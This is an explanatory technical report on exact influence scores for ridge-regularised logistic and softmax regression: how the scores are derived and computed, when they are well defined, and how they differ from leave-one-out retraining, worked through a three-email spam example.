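# Exact Influence Scores for Logistic Regression and Other Convex Models, and Their Use as Ground Truth

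## What it means for a training example to influence a model

An influence score estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. The difference can be in any measurable property of the model, such as its error on a test image or the probability it assigns to a patient's return to hospital. People compute these scores to find mislabelled data or to trace a bad prediction back to the records behind it. For large neural networks, the scores are approximations, and it is hard to know how accurate they are. For a family of simpler models, of which logistic regression is the best known, a computer can calculate both the score and the true difference to full numerical precision. Researchers therefore use the simpler models to check the methods they apply to the large ones.

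The direct way to learn what an example contributed is to delete it, fit the model again and compare the two models. This is leave-one-out retraining, and the change it measures is the removal effect. Doing this for each of n examples takes n fits in addition to the original. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits; at one minute a fit, refitting without each image in turn would take 38 days. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, scored five million sentences from the training data of small language models, which would have required five million more training runs with leave-one-out retraining.

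Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that the fits are independent, so they can run in parallel, and that anyone who stores all n + 1 models can study a new test case later without training anything. Neural networks require more training runs, because two runs on identical data usually produce different models. The result of one refit then combines the effect of the deletion with random variation between runs, and halving the error from that variation takes about four times as many runs. A logistic regression with a suitable penalty has only one best fit, so a single refit per example is enough to measure the effect of deleting it.

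### Loss, gradient and Hessian on three emails

Suppose a spam filter uses one feature of an email, the number of times, x, that "prize" occurs in it. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else. Logistic regression multiplies x by a parameter θ and passes the product through the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If θ is 2 and "prize" occurs once, the model gives the email a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88 of being spam. With many features, x and θ become lists of numbers (vectors), and the product becomes θ·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

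The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For logistic regression it is log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), which equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. In the case just described, the loss is 0.13 if the email is spam and 2.13 if it is not.

Suppose there are three training emails: a spam message with one "prize", a spam message with two, and a legitimate message with one. Fitting the model means finding the θ that minimises the training objective, which is the sum of the losses on all the training examples plus any penalty. Ridge (L2) regularisation keeps the parameters closer to zero by adding a penalty of half λ times the squared length of θ, where the modeller chooses the constant λ. For these emails, the best θ is 0.756 without a penalty and 0.410 with λ = 1. All later discussion of these emails uses the second value, written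 θ̂, as the fitted model.

The gradient is the vector of a function's first derivatives with respect to the parameters. For a single parameter, it is the slope. At θ = 0 the slope of the training objective is −1, so raising θ by 0.01 lowers the objective by about 0.01. At the minimum, θ̂, the slope is zero because the slopes of the individual terms cancel: −0.40 and −0.61 for the two spam messages, +0.60 for the legitimate one, and +0.41 for the penalty. If one email is deleted, the remaining slopes no longer cancel at θ̂, so the minimum moves.

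How far θ̂ moves depends on the curvature, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. The three-email example has only one parameter, so its Hessian is a single number, 2.33 at θ̂. Shifting θ by 0.1 from the minimum therefore changes the slope from zero to roughly 0.23. The emails contribute 1.33 of that curvature and the ridge penalty contributes 1.

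### The score and its sign

The influence formula combines these ingredients. Let f be the quantity of interest, say the loss on a test example, and let ℓ be the loss on the training example in question. Then

score = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, H is the Hessian of the whole training objective with the penalty included, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. In words: the gradient of the measured quantity, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of one example's loss. The formula comes from asking how the minimum shifts as the weight on that one example starts to fall. A score is exact when someone computes all three pieces at the minimum and does not approximate the Hessian.

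In the email example, suppose the test case is a fourth message, spam with one "prize". The fitted model's loss on it is 0.509, and the slope of that loss at θ̂ is −0.40. The loss on the two-"prize" spam message has a slope of −0.61. Dividing that slope by the curvature of 2.33 gives −0.26, the predicted change in θ if the message is removed from the training set. Multiplying this change by the test slope of −0.40 gives a score of 0.105, the predicted rise in test loss without the message.

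Throughout this report, a score is the predicted change in the measured quantity when the example is removed. When the quantity is test loss, a positive score marks a helpful example, whose removal would increase the loss, and a negative score marks a harmful one. Conventions differ between papers, which causes confusion. Hammoudeh and Lowd define leave-one-out influence with the same sign as here. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example more weight, which flips the sign, and they average the losses where the objective above sums them. Multiplying their score by −1/n converts it to the convention used here, apart from a small difference in how they count the penalty.

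In one experiment on real data, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. The researchers deliberately skewed the data by removing 20 of the children who were not readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The score was strongly positive for the training child who was not readmitted and strongly negative for the other three. The fitted parameters would not have exposed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the indicator for being a child.

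The Hessian for that model has only 127 rows. The digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries and takes up about half a gigabyte. A small language model of the kind Sindlinger and colleagues trained has on the order of 100 million parameters. Its Hessian would have 10¹⁶ entries and take up some 40 petabytes at four bytes each, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Approximate influence methods therefore keep the formula but replace the inverse Hessian with something easier to compute, ranging from a factored version of the matrix to no curvature correction at all. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) treats this step as the main practical bottleneck and examines whether more faithful replacements are worth the extra computation.

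### From the jackknife to machine learning

The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, started from the jackknife, which gauges the reliability of an estimate by omitting each observation in turn and recomputing. Omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead reduced its weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction went to zero, which replaces the recomputation with a derivative. For estimates that solve an equation, the memorandum already has the one-parameter version of the formula above, without the penalty. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what the abstract calls "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" to learn how robust an estimate is to small disturbances in the data. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative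 Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) recounts how the two used the same mathematics for different purposes. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, returned to removing observations entirely. Cook's distance measures how far the whole set of estimated coefficients moves when one point is removed, and for least-squares regression it can be calculated from the original fit, without running n + 1 regressions. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, removing 1951 moved the estimates most, although 1956 lay furthest from the fitted values after Cook adjusted for each residual's expected spread. Pregibon extended this kind of diagnostic to logistic regression in 1981. The early experiments were tiny; Koh and Liang cite one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. In 2017 they brought the method to machine learning, with a way to compute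 scores without writing down the Hessian, and tried it on neural networks for which the theory no longer holds.

### A derivative is not a deletion

Jaeckel and Cook were answering slightly different questions, and the difference survives in every modern use of influence scores. The formula gives the rate at which the model changes as an example begins to lose weight. Deletion takes the weight all the way to zero. The three emails are few enough to do both:

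| Deleted email | θ after refitting | Exact score | Removal effect on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, one "prize" | 0.224 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| Spam, two "prizes" | 0.000 | 0.105 | 0.184 |
| Legitimate, one "prize" | 0.715 | −0.103 | −0.111 |

The scores in the table are computed exactly, apart from rounding. Their signs and order are right, but the second email's score is only a little over half its true effect. That email contributes 0.85 to the total curvature of 2.33, so removing it lowers the curvature and θ moves further than the formula predicts.

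Three emails are an extreme case, since each is a third of the data. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic one, a ridge-regularised logistic regression with 20,000 images of clothing. They computed the exact effects of deleting an example and of slightly increasing its weight, then compared the two rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the smallest change in weight, which is the closest to a derivative, tau was 0.980, so about 99% of pairs of examples were in the same order. For the largest, it fell to 0.771. The signs agreed less well, matching for only 78% of examples even with the smallest change in weight. Adding the same amount to every score would produce that pattern, because it can change the sign of small scores without changing the order.

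A score can therefore be exact as a derivative and still be inexact as a prediction of what happens when an example is removed. If an approximate method's scores poorly match the results of retraining a network, the method may have approximated the Hessian badly, or it may have estimated the derivative accurately in a case where the derivative predicts removal poorly. Retraining alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. With logistic regression, one can compute the approximate score, the exact score and the effect of removal, then measure the gap between the two scores separately from the gap between the exact score and the effect of removal.

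## Why convexity and ridge regularisation make the score well defined

Comparing an exact score with a refit only makes sense if there is exactly one best model before the deletion and one after it. Logistic regression without a penalty does not guarantee this, because its training objective can have no minimum or infinitely many. On some data sets, the influence formula gives a plausible number even though the refitted model does not exist. A ridge penalty ensures nearly all the conditions needed to derive the formula.

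### Deriving the formula

Write J(θ) for the training objective, penalty included, and ℓ(θ) for the loss on the example of interest. Now take away a fraction ε of that example's weight:

J(θ) − ε ℓ(θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original objective, and at ε = 1 the example has gone. Let θ(ε) be the minimiser, so that θ(0) is the fitted model θ̂. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0

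Differentiate this equation with respect to ε. Both terms change because θ(ε) moves, and the second also changes because ε multiplies it. With ∇² for the Hessian and θ′ for the rate at which the minimum moves,

[∇²J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇²ℓ(θ(ε))] θ′(ε) − ∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0

Setting ε to zero leaves H θ′(0) = ∇ℓ(θ̂), and therefore

θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂)

Multiplying this initial rate by the gradient of the measured quantity gives the score, which is the predicted change at ε = 1 if the rate stayed constant. For the legitimate email from the three-email example, with λ = 1, the rate is 0.601/2.329 = 0.258. Removing 1% of the email's weight moves θ from 0.4097 to 0.4123, which matches this rate. Removing all of it moves θ to 0.715, but a constant rate would give 0.668.

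The calculation assumes that θ(ε) exists and has a derivative. The implicit function theorem guarantees both for small ε if the zero-gradient equation holds at ε = 0, its left-hand side has continuous derivatives, and the matrix multiplying θ′ is invertible there. Exactly one smooth curve of solutions then passes through θ̂. Fisher, Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, credit this argument to Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) write it out in full in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Koh and Liang derive the same formula with a Taylor expansion, which they describe as not fully rigorous.

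The theorem requires the gradient to be zero at θ̂, so the optimiser must have run to convergence; large neural networks often fail this condition. The theorem also requires the Hessian to be invertible and the loss to have two continuous derivatives. The requirement on the loss excludes some popular convex models. A linear support vector machine, for example, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the label times the model's output. Its graph is two straight lines meeting at a kink. The second derivative is zero on both lines, however close an example lies to the kink. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to such a model, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, it considerably overestimated the effects of removal. They then kept the trained weights but smoothed the kink slightly when computing the scores. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes then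 had a correlation of 0.95. The logistic loss does not need this change because it is smooth everywhere.

A unique minimum matters for the comparison with retraining. If the objective has several minima, the curve from θ̂ follows one of them, while a refit from scratch may end up at another. The theorem itself does not require uniqueness, because it only describes what happens near θ̂.

### Convex, strictly convex and strongly convex

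A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a twice-differentiable function, this means that the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, are never negative. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a suboptimal one. But the function may have many minima, if it is flat at the bottom, or none, if it keeps decreasing without reaching a lowest value.

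Strict convexity requires the line segment between any two points on the graph to stay above the graph except at its ends, which allows at most one minimum. This condition is too weak for the influence formula. For example, exp(−θ) is strictly convex but has no minimum. The function θ⁴ is strictly convex and has a minimum at zero, but its second derivative there is also zero. Subtracting εθ moves the minimum to the cube root of ε/4, whose derivative with respect to ε is infinite at ε = 0, and the influence formula divides by zero. Koh and Liang describe their assumption as strict convexity, but their derivation uses the stronger condition they state beside it, that the Hessian's eigenvalues at the minimum are all positive.

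A function is strongly convex if, for some fixed m > 0, every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least m at every θ. Such a function has exactly one minimum, and its Hessian is invertible everywhere. Strong convexity also makes convergence easy to check, because the distance from the current parameters to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by m.

### What ridge adds to the logistic loss

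The Hessian of the logistic loss on one example is

σ(θ·x) σ(−θ·x) x xᵀ

The two sigmoids are the probabilities the model gives to the two labels, and x xᵀ is the matrix of products of the example's features. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex, and so is any sum of such losses. But the product of the sigmoids has no positive lower bound: it is 0.25 when θ·x is 0, about 0.0066 when θ·x is 5, and about 0.000045 when θ·x is 10. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the whole Hessian almost always decays exponentially as θ gets longer in a fixed direction. Logistic regression without a penalty is therefore not strongly convex over the full parameter space, whatever the data.

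The Hessian of the ridge penalty is λ times the identity matrix. Adding it to the Hessian of the loss raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Since the loss is convex, its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of the total is at least λ and every eigenvalue of the inverse is at most 1/λ. The objective is therefore strongly convex for any data set.

The ridge penalty also limits how far the parameters can move. The gradient of the logistic loss on one example is never longer than x, so the shift that the formula predicts and the true shift after refitting are both at most the length of x divided by λ. The penalty stays in place while the example loses weight, so the curve θ(ε) is defined all the way from the original fit to the refit. Past ε = 1 the example would have negative weight, and convexity would no longer be guaranteed. Bae and colleagues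 note this limit, which is ε = 1/N in their averaged notation.

How useful the curvature floor is depends on λ. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) chose λ by cross-validation, which measures how well the model predicts held-out data. On their six data sets, λ divided by the number of examples was between 0.0001 and 0.022. Rubinstein and Hopkins object that with penalties this small, error bounds that rely on the floor are too loose to be informative. Their analysis requires strong curvature only near the estimated new minimum.

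### Separable data

Training data are separable if some θ classifies every example correctly. Scaling up that θ makes every prediction more confident and every loss smaller, so without a penalty the objective approaches zero but never reaches it, a result that *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) states formally. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) take the full, slightly stricter criterion from a theorem of Albert and Anderson, which says that a finite minimum exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every non-zero θ gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. A boundary that passes exactly through some examples and has all the others on their correct sides therefore also rules out a minimum. Statisticians worked this out in the early 1980s, but *On functional logistic regression* (2018)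 remarks that users of the method still sometimes overlook it.

Separability is common when there are many features. If the labels are coin flips, unrelated to the features, Cover's theorem puts the threshold at one feature for every two examples. In large data sets with more features than that, the classes are almost certainly separable. Candès and Sur proved that for Gaussian features the threshold falls as the labels depend more strongly on the features, or as one class becomes more common. With 90% of the labels in one class and no dependence on the features, the theoretical threshold is 0.255 features per example. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, a finite minimum existed in every run below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. The spam classifier that Koh and colleagues studied had 3,289 features for 4,137 emails, a ratio of 0.8. The threshold is only a guide here because word counts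 are not Gaussian, but without its penalty that model may well have no finite minimum.

Removing one example can also make overlapping data separable, as it does with the three emails. Let A be the spam message with one "prize", B the spam message with two, and C the legitimate message. Their margins, the label times the feature, are 1, 2 and −1. C has the same word count as A but the opposite label, as a mislabelled email might. Any positive θ classifies A and B correctly and C incorrectly, and any negative θ does the reverse, so the data overlap and the unpenalised objective has a minimum, at θ = 0.756. The curvature there is 1.027 and the slope of C's loss is 0.681, so the formula predicts that removing C will raise θ by 0.663, to about 1.42.

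Every condition of the derivation holds at θ = 0.756, but the formula's prediction for removing C is still meaningless, because A and B are separable and the minimum without C is at infinity. As C's weight falls to a half, a tenth and a hundredth of its original value, the best θ rises to 1.22, 2.47 and 4.62, and each further factor of ten adds about 2.3. The formula gives the correct initial slope of this curve, but θ has no finite value at zero weight for it to predict.

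Any positive λ creates an endpoint:

| λ | θ with all three emails | Predicted θ without C | Actual θ without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.756 | 1.419 | no finite minimum |
| 0.01 | 0.749 | 1.400 | 3.411 |
| 0.1 | 0.691 | 1.252 | 1.847 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.668 | 0.715 |

At λ = 0.01 the objective is strongly convex and the derivation is sound, yet the formula predicts only about a quarter of the actual shift. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, saw a similar pattern on a real task, distinguishing photographs of dogs from those of fish. When they varied λ, influence estimates matched refitting only under strong regularisation. A large penalty dominates the Hessian, so removing examples hardly changes it.

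### More parameters than examples

The dog and fish classifier has 2,048 parameters and 1,800 training images. Under the logistic loss, each image curves the objective only along its own feature vector, so the training set can curve it in at most 1,800 independent directions. That leaves at least 248 independent directions with no curvature. Moving θ along one of them changes no training prediction, and without a penalty the Hessian has no inverse. *On the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate and convergence rate* (2020) calls these directions "wasted parameters" and suggests eliminating them, which leaves a smaller model with the same loss.

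Elimination alone does not always help. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, some θ gives every training example an output with the correct sign. The data are then separable, and there is no minimum at which to compute a Hessian. Ridge regularisation fixes both the flat directions and the missing minimum. It adds curvature λ in the flat directions, and because the training loss is constant along them, the penalty makes the fitted θ's component there zero. *Rescaled Influence Functions* allows far more parameters than examples in its theory, provided the objective includes a regulariser.

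### Softmax regression

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to K classes. Each class has its own weight vector, whose product with the input x is the class's logit. The model exponentiates the K logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Adding the same vector to all K weight vectors changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if the loss has one minimum, it has infinitely many, as *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) notes. If p is the vector of class probabilities for an example, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) points out that this matrix sends the all-ones vector to zero whatever p is. More data therefore cannot remove these flat directions. Koh and Liang's digit classifier has 784 weights for each of ten digits, so without the penalty its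 loss has at least 784 independent flat directions in a 7,840-dimensional weight space.

The flatness also causes trouble for Newton-type methods, which repeatedly minimise a quadratic approximation to the objective. Kan, Nagy and Ruthotto (2024), in *LSEMINK*, warn that for losses of this kind the approximation can be unbounded below, and they shift the Hessian to prevent this.

There are two common ways to make the softmax minimum unique. One is to fix the weights of a baseline class at zero and fit the other K − 1 vectors, as *Fisher Width* (2026) does. This removes the redundancy, but separable data still have no minimum. The other is to keep all K vectors and add ridge, which selects the solution whose weight vectors sum to zero. If ridge is also added to the baseline version, the two are different models. With two classes, the baseline version is ordinary logistic regression with penalty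 λθ²/2. The full version splits θ into θ/2 for one class and −θ/2 for the other, so its penalty is only λθ²/4. For the three emails with λ = 1, the baseline version gives θ = 0.410 and the full version gives 0.525. Scores computed with one version will therefore disagree with refits that use the other, for a reason unrelated to influence functions.

### An unpenalised intercept

Most fitted models include an intercept, a constant added to θ·x, and most software leaves it unpenalised so that the model can match the overall frequency of each class. The ridge penalty then adds no curvature along the intercept. In binary logistic regression, the Hessian at any finite fit is still invertible because every example contributes some curvature in that direction. But this curvature can be arbitrarily small, so the 1/λ bound on the inverse Hessian no longer holds.

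If the intercept is not penalised, a finite minimum exists only when the training data contain both classes. Suppose the filter for the three emails has an unpenalised intercept, with λ = 1 on θ, and C is the only legitimate message. With C in the data, the best intercept is 0.31. The formula predicts that removing C will raise it to 1.51, but the remaining emails are all spam, so the intercept goes to infinity. Large data sets rarely have so few examples of a class, but a test that deletes whole groups of examples could remove them all.

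In softmax regression with unpenalised intercepts, adding the same constant to all K intercepts changes neither the loss nor the penalty. The Hessian is therefore singular for every λ unless the modeller fixes one intercept or penalises all of them.

### Conventions for λ

Two papers can report the same λ but use different penalties. Koh and colleagues sum the losses, as here, but list λ/n in their table of data sets. For the hospital readmission data, λ/n is 0.00022, so with 20,000 patients λ is about 4.4. Using 0.00022 as λ in a summed objective would make the penalty 20,000 times too weak. Scikit-learn's `LogisticRegression` instead takes the inverse of the regularisation strength, so a smaller setting means a stronger penalty.

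Papers also differ on what happens to the penalty when an example is removed. Koh and colleagues leave it unchanged. Koh and Liang, Bae and colleagues, and *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) fold it into the loss on each example, which simplifies the zero-gradient condition. Each example then carries 1/n of the penalty, and removing the example removes that share. For the three emails, removing C under this convention lowers λ from 1 to 2/3. The refit gives 0.880 instead of 0.715, and the formula, with a third of the penalty's gradient added to C's, gives 0.726 instead of 0.668. With 20,000 patients, λ would change by one part in 20,000, which hardly matters, but in small data sets scores and refits have to follow the same convention.

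Fisher and colleagues give an example extra weight by taking it evenly from the whole data set. To first order, the result is the same as if they added the weight without taking it from anywhere. The full gradient is zero at the minimum, so scaling all the losses down together does not move the minimum.

λ is part of the model, so increasing it to make the scores more stable also changes the fit they describe. Damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian only when computing scores, leaves the fit unchanged, but the result is no longer the derivative of that fit. In the three-email example, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 brings the formula close to the refit, but it also lowers θ̂ from 0.749 to 0.410. The more accurate scores therefore describe a more cautious filter, which gives an email with one "prize" a 60% probability of being spam instead of 68%.

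## Computing the exact score for logistic regression

A penalised logistic regression has one minimum and an invertible Hessian, so a computer can evaluate the influence formula directly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of parameters, and p the model's probability that an example is positive (spam, in the email case). The calculation has six steps.

1. Fit the model until the gradient of the training objective is practically zero. Newton's method does this with the full Hessian at every step. L-BFGS, a common alternative, infers the curvature from its last few steps and never builds the Hessian.
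2. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss. This is (p − 1)x for a positive example and px for a negative one, so the program stores only one extra number per example.
3. Form the Hessian: add up p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training examples, then add λ to every diagonal entry. An intercept counts as a feature that always equals 1. If the model leaves it unpenalised, its diagonal entry gets no λ.
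4. Factor the Hessian once. Cholesky's method writes H as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The method works only if all the eigenvalues of H are positive, so a failure here usually means a missing penalty or a bug.
5. For each test example, solve Hs = ∇f for s, using L and then Lᵀ. The solution s is the inverse-Hessian-vector product, the inverse Hessian times the test gradient.
6. Take the dot product of s with each training gradient. These products are the scores.

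The program factorises H once and reuses the factors for every test example, so it never has to compute H⁻¹. For each test example, one solve gives the scores of all n training examples.

### The three emails, step by step

The calculation for the spam messages A and B and the legitimate message C, with λ = 1, is short because there is only one parameter. At θ = 0, the objective has slope −1 and curvature 2.5, so the first Newton step goes to θ = 0.4, where the slope is −0.023. The second step reaches 0.40971, where the slope is −0.000035, and the third reaches 0.40972, where the slope has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁰. Close to the minimum, each Newton step roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

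The curvature at this θ̂ is 0.240 from A, 0.849 from B, 0.240 from C and 1 from the penalty, 2.329 in all. Dividing −0.399, the slope of the loss on the test email, by 2.329 gives s = −0.171, and multiplying s by each training gradient gives the scores:

| Email | Probability of spam | Gradient | Predicted change in θ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.601 | −0.399 | −0.171 | 0.068 |
| B | 0.694 | −0.612 | −0.263 | 0.105 |
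| C | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.258 | −0.103 |

### Several classes

Softmax regression uses the same six steps with larger gradients and a larger Hessian. Let p_k be the probability of class k, and let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)x, and the full gradient stacks these vectors for all K classes. The Hessian is a K-by-K grid of blocks. Movellan (2013) shows in *Tutorial on Multinomial Logistic Regression* that each example adds p_k(1 − p_k)xxᵀ to the diagonal block for class k and −p_j p_k xxᵀ to the block for classes j and k. The penalty again adds λ along the main diagonal.

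The off-diagonal blocks arise because the probabilities have to sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Dropping these blocks would make the score inexact. They are zero only in a different model, the one-versus-rest scheme, which fits K separate binary regressions. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, every solver except liblinear minimises the full softmax loss when there are three or more classes. Liblinear handles only two classes, so users have to wrap it in a one-versus-rest scheme to handle more.

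### What it costs

Forming the Hessian takes on the order of nd² operations, and factoring it takes on the order of d³. For Koh and Liang's ten-class digit classifier, with 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters, forming the matrix takes about 3.4 × 10¹² multiplications. Factoring it by Cholesky's method takes about d³/3 more, or 1.6 × 10¹¹. At 10¹¹ multiplications a second, forming the matrix would take about half a minute and factoring it about two seconds. Each test image would then take a few thousandths of a second.

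The Hessian fits easily in memory at this size, but it stops fitting well before models reach the size of modern networks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, computed scores with an explicit Hessian for a digit classifier of this size. They then tried a small three-layer network with 0.11 million parameters on the same images. Its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up about 48 gigabytes in single precision, which is all the memory on the graphics card they used, so the computation failed.

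With a billion parameters, factoring the Hessian would also take too long. It would require about 3 × 10²⁶ multiplications, or roughly 10,000 years at 10¹⁵ multiplications per second.

### Numerical accuracy

Even an exact score contains optimiser and rounding errors, which in a careless setup can exceed the effect of a single example.

Optimisers often stop too early to give exact influence scores. The default tolerance in scikit-learn is 0.0001. In a copy of its code in another Python package, watex's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic*, L-BFGS stops once no component of the gradient exceeds the tolerance. The same tolerance is looser when the software averages the losses instead of summing them. With 20,000 hospital patients, a gradient component of 0.0001 in the averaged objective corresponds to 2 in the summed one. If the features lie between 0 and 1, no single patient's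 gradient has a component larger than 1. Finishing the optimisation could then move the parameters further than deleting a patient would.

The score changes little when the fit is slightly off. If the email fit stops after one Newton step, at θ = 0.4, C's score is −0.1028 instead of −0.1030. Comparisons between two fits are less accurate. In an appendix, Koh and Liang consider changing an example's weight at an unconverged point and then taking a Newton step. The step is approximately the shift that the formula predicts plus a shift due to the leftover gradient, and this second shift is the same whichever example changes weight. Retraining from a loosely converged model can therefore add a similar offset to every measured effect, which preserves the ranking but may flip the signs of small effects. One or two Newton steps after the solver stops can fix this with little extra computation, since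 the exact score requires the Hessian anyway.

Rounding matters when the Hessian is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. The ratio of the two is the condition number, and as a rule of thumb, a linear solve can lose about k decimal digits when the condition number is 10ᵏ. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* gives a bound for softmax models: when the objective averages the losses, no eigenvalue of the loss Hessian exceeds half the largest eigenvalue of the average xxᵀ. For digit images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, that is at most 392. Koh and Liang used a penalty of 0.01, so the condition number is at most about 39,000 and the solve can lose four or five digits. Double precision has about 16 digits, so about 11 remain. Single precision, the default in PyTorch and most other neural-network software, has about seven, so only two or three may remain.

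A tiny penalty makes this much worse. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) estimates the test loss of a two-layer network by cross-validation without retraining. The network had 30,000 hidden units and a weight decay (a ridge-type penalty) of 10⁻⁸, chosen so that the Hessian would probably be ill-conditioned. The Hessian-based estimate did not converge to the correct value, while an estimate based on a different curvature matrix, the Fisher information, followed the test loss. Ill-conditioning may not be the only cause, because the network was not convex and each estimate was for removing about a fifth of the training data.

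Computing the Hessian explicitly does not guarantee an exact score either. Deng and colleagues fitted their logistic regression with 20 passes of stochastic gradient descent, which may not bring the gradient close to zero. They also added damping to the Hessian, trying six values between 0.00001 and 0.1 and reporting the best result. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark of practical methods, but the resulting scores are not the derivative of a converged fit.

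### Checking the score by changing a weight

The score is a derivative with respect to an example's weight, so two extra fits can check it, one with the weight slightly below its full value and one with it slightly above. The difference between the results, divided by the difference in weight, should match the formula. Scikit-learn accepts such weights through the `sample_weight` argument of its `fit` method.

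The best θ is 0.412306 when C's weight is 0.99 and 0.407145 when it is 1.01. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 0.258, the predicted change in the table. Using only the fit at 0.99 and the original fit would give a rate about 0.15% too high, because θ does not change linearly with the weight. Using weights on both sides of 1 reduces the error to about 0.0003%.

Both fits have to converge tightly, because dividing by a small difference in weight magnifies their errors. If the weights are 0.999 and 1.001 and each fit stops with a slope of 0.0001, the estimated rate could be off by 0.043, a sixth of its true value. With slopes of 10⁻¹⁰, the error is at most 0.00000004. Single precision is often too coarse for this check. If removing an example would raise a test loss of 0.5 by 0.00001, changing its weight by 1% changes the loss by only 10⁻⁷, which is less than twice the gap of 6 × 10⁻⁸ between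 neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 0.5.

Checking a few examples is usually enough to reveal a wrong sign, a missing penalty or a mix-up between sums and averages, because such mistakes tend to affect every score. Even teaching material contains them. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* correctly derives the gradient for one example as (p − y) times the features, but its formula for many examples has (y − p). Movellan also gives the quadratic penalty a minus sign in an objective that is meant to be minimised. Copying that sign into the Hessian for the three emails would give a curvature of 0.33 instead of 2.33. The predicted rise in θ from removing C would then be 1.83 instead of 0.26, an error that the fits at 0.99 and 1.01 would reveal immediately.

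### The formula factor by factor

For binary logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, substituting the gradients into the influence formula gives

score = y_test y · σ(−y_test θ̂·x_test) · σ(−y θ̂·x) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x

The product y_test y is +1 if the two examples have the same label and −1 if they do not. The first sigmoid is the model's error on the test example, meaning the probability it gives to the wrong label, and the second is its error on the training example. The last factor measures how similar the two examples' features are, weighted by the inverse Hessian.

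The test error is the same factor in every score for a given test example, so it does not affect the ranking of the training examples. It does affect comparisons between test examples, because all of a test example's scores are close to zero if the model classifies it correctly with near certainty.

The training error gives more influence to examples that the model fits badly. In Koh and Liang's classifier of dogs and fish, one training photograph contained both animals. The model gave its label a probability of 77%, so its error is 0.23. Every other training image got at least 90%, so none has an error above 0.10. Among the three emails, A and C have identical features, but C has the larger score in absolute terms because its error is 0.601 and A's is 0.399. B has the smallest error, 0.306, but the largest score, because its feature is twice as big.

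With one parameter, the inverse Hessian only rescales the similarity. With several, it can reverse the sign. Suppose two pixels are usually dark together, and the Hessian is

H = [10 9; 9 10]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The curvature is 19 in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. Take a training image x = (2, 1) and a test image x_test = (1, 2). Their ordinary dot product is 4, which makes them look similar. Along the shared direction they do agree, and this contributes 4.5/19 = 0.24 to the weighted similarity. Along the other direction they point opposite ways, which contributes −0.5/1 = −0.5. The total is −0.26. If both images have the same label, the training image is harmful to the test image, even though the two look alike.

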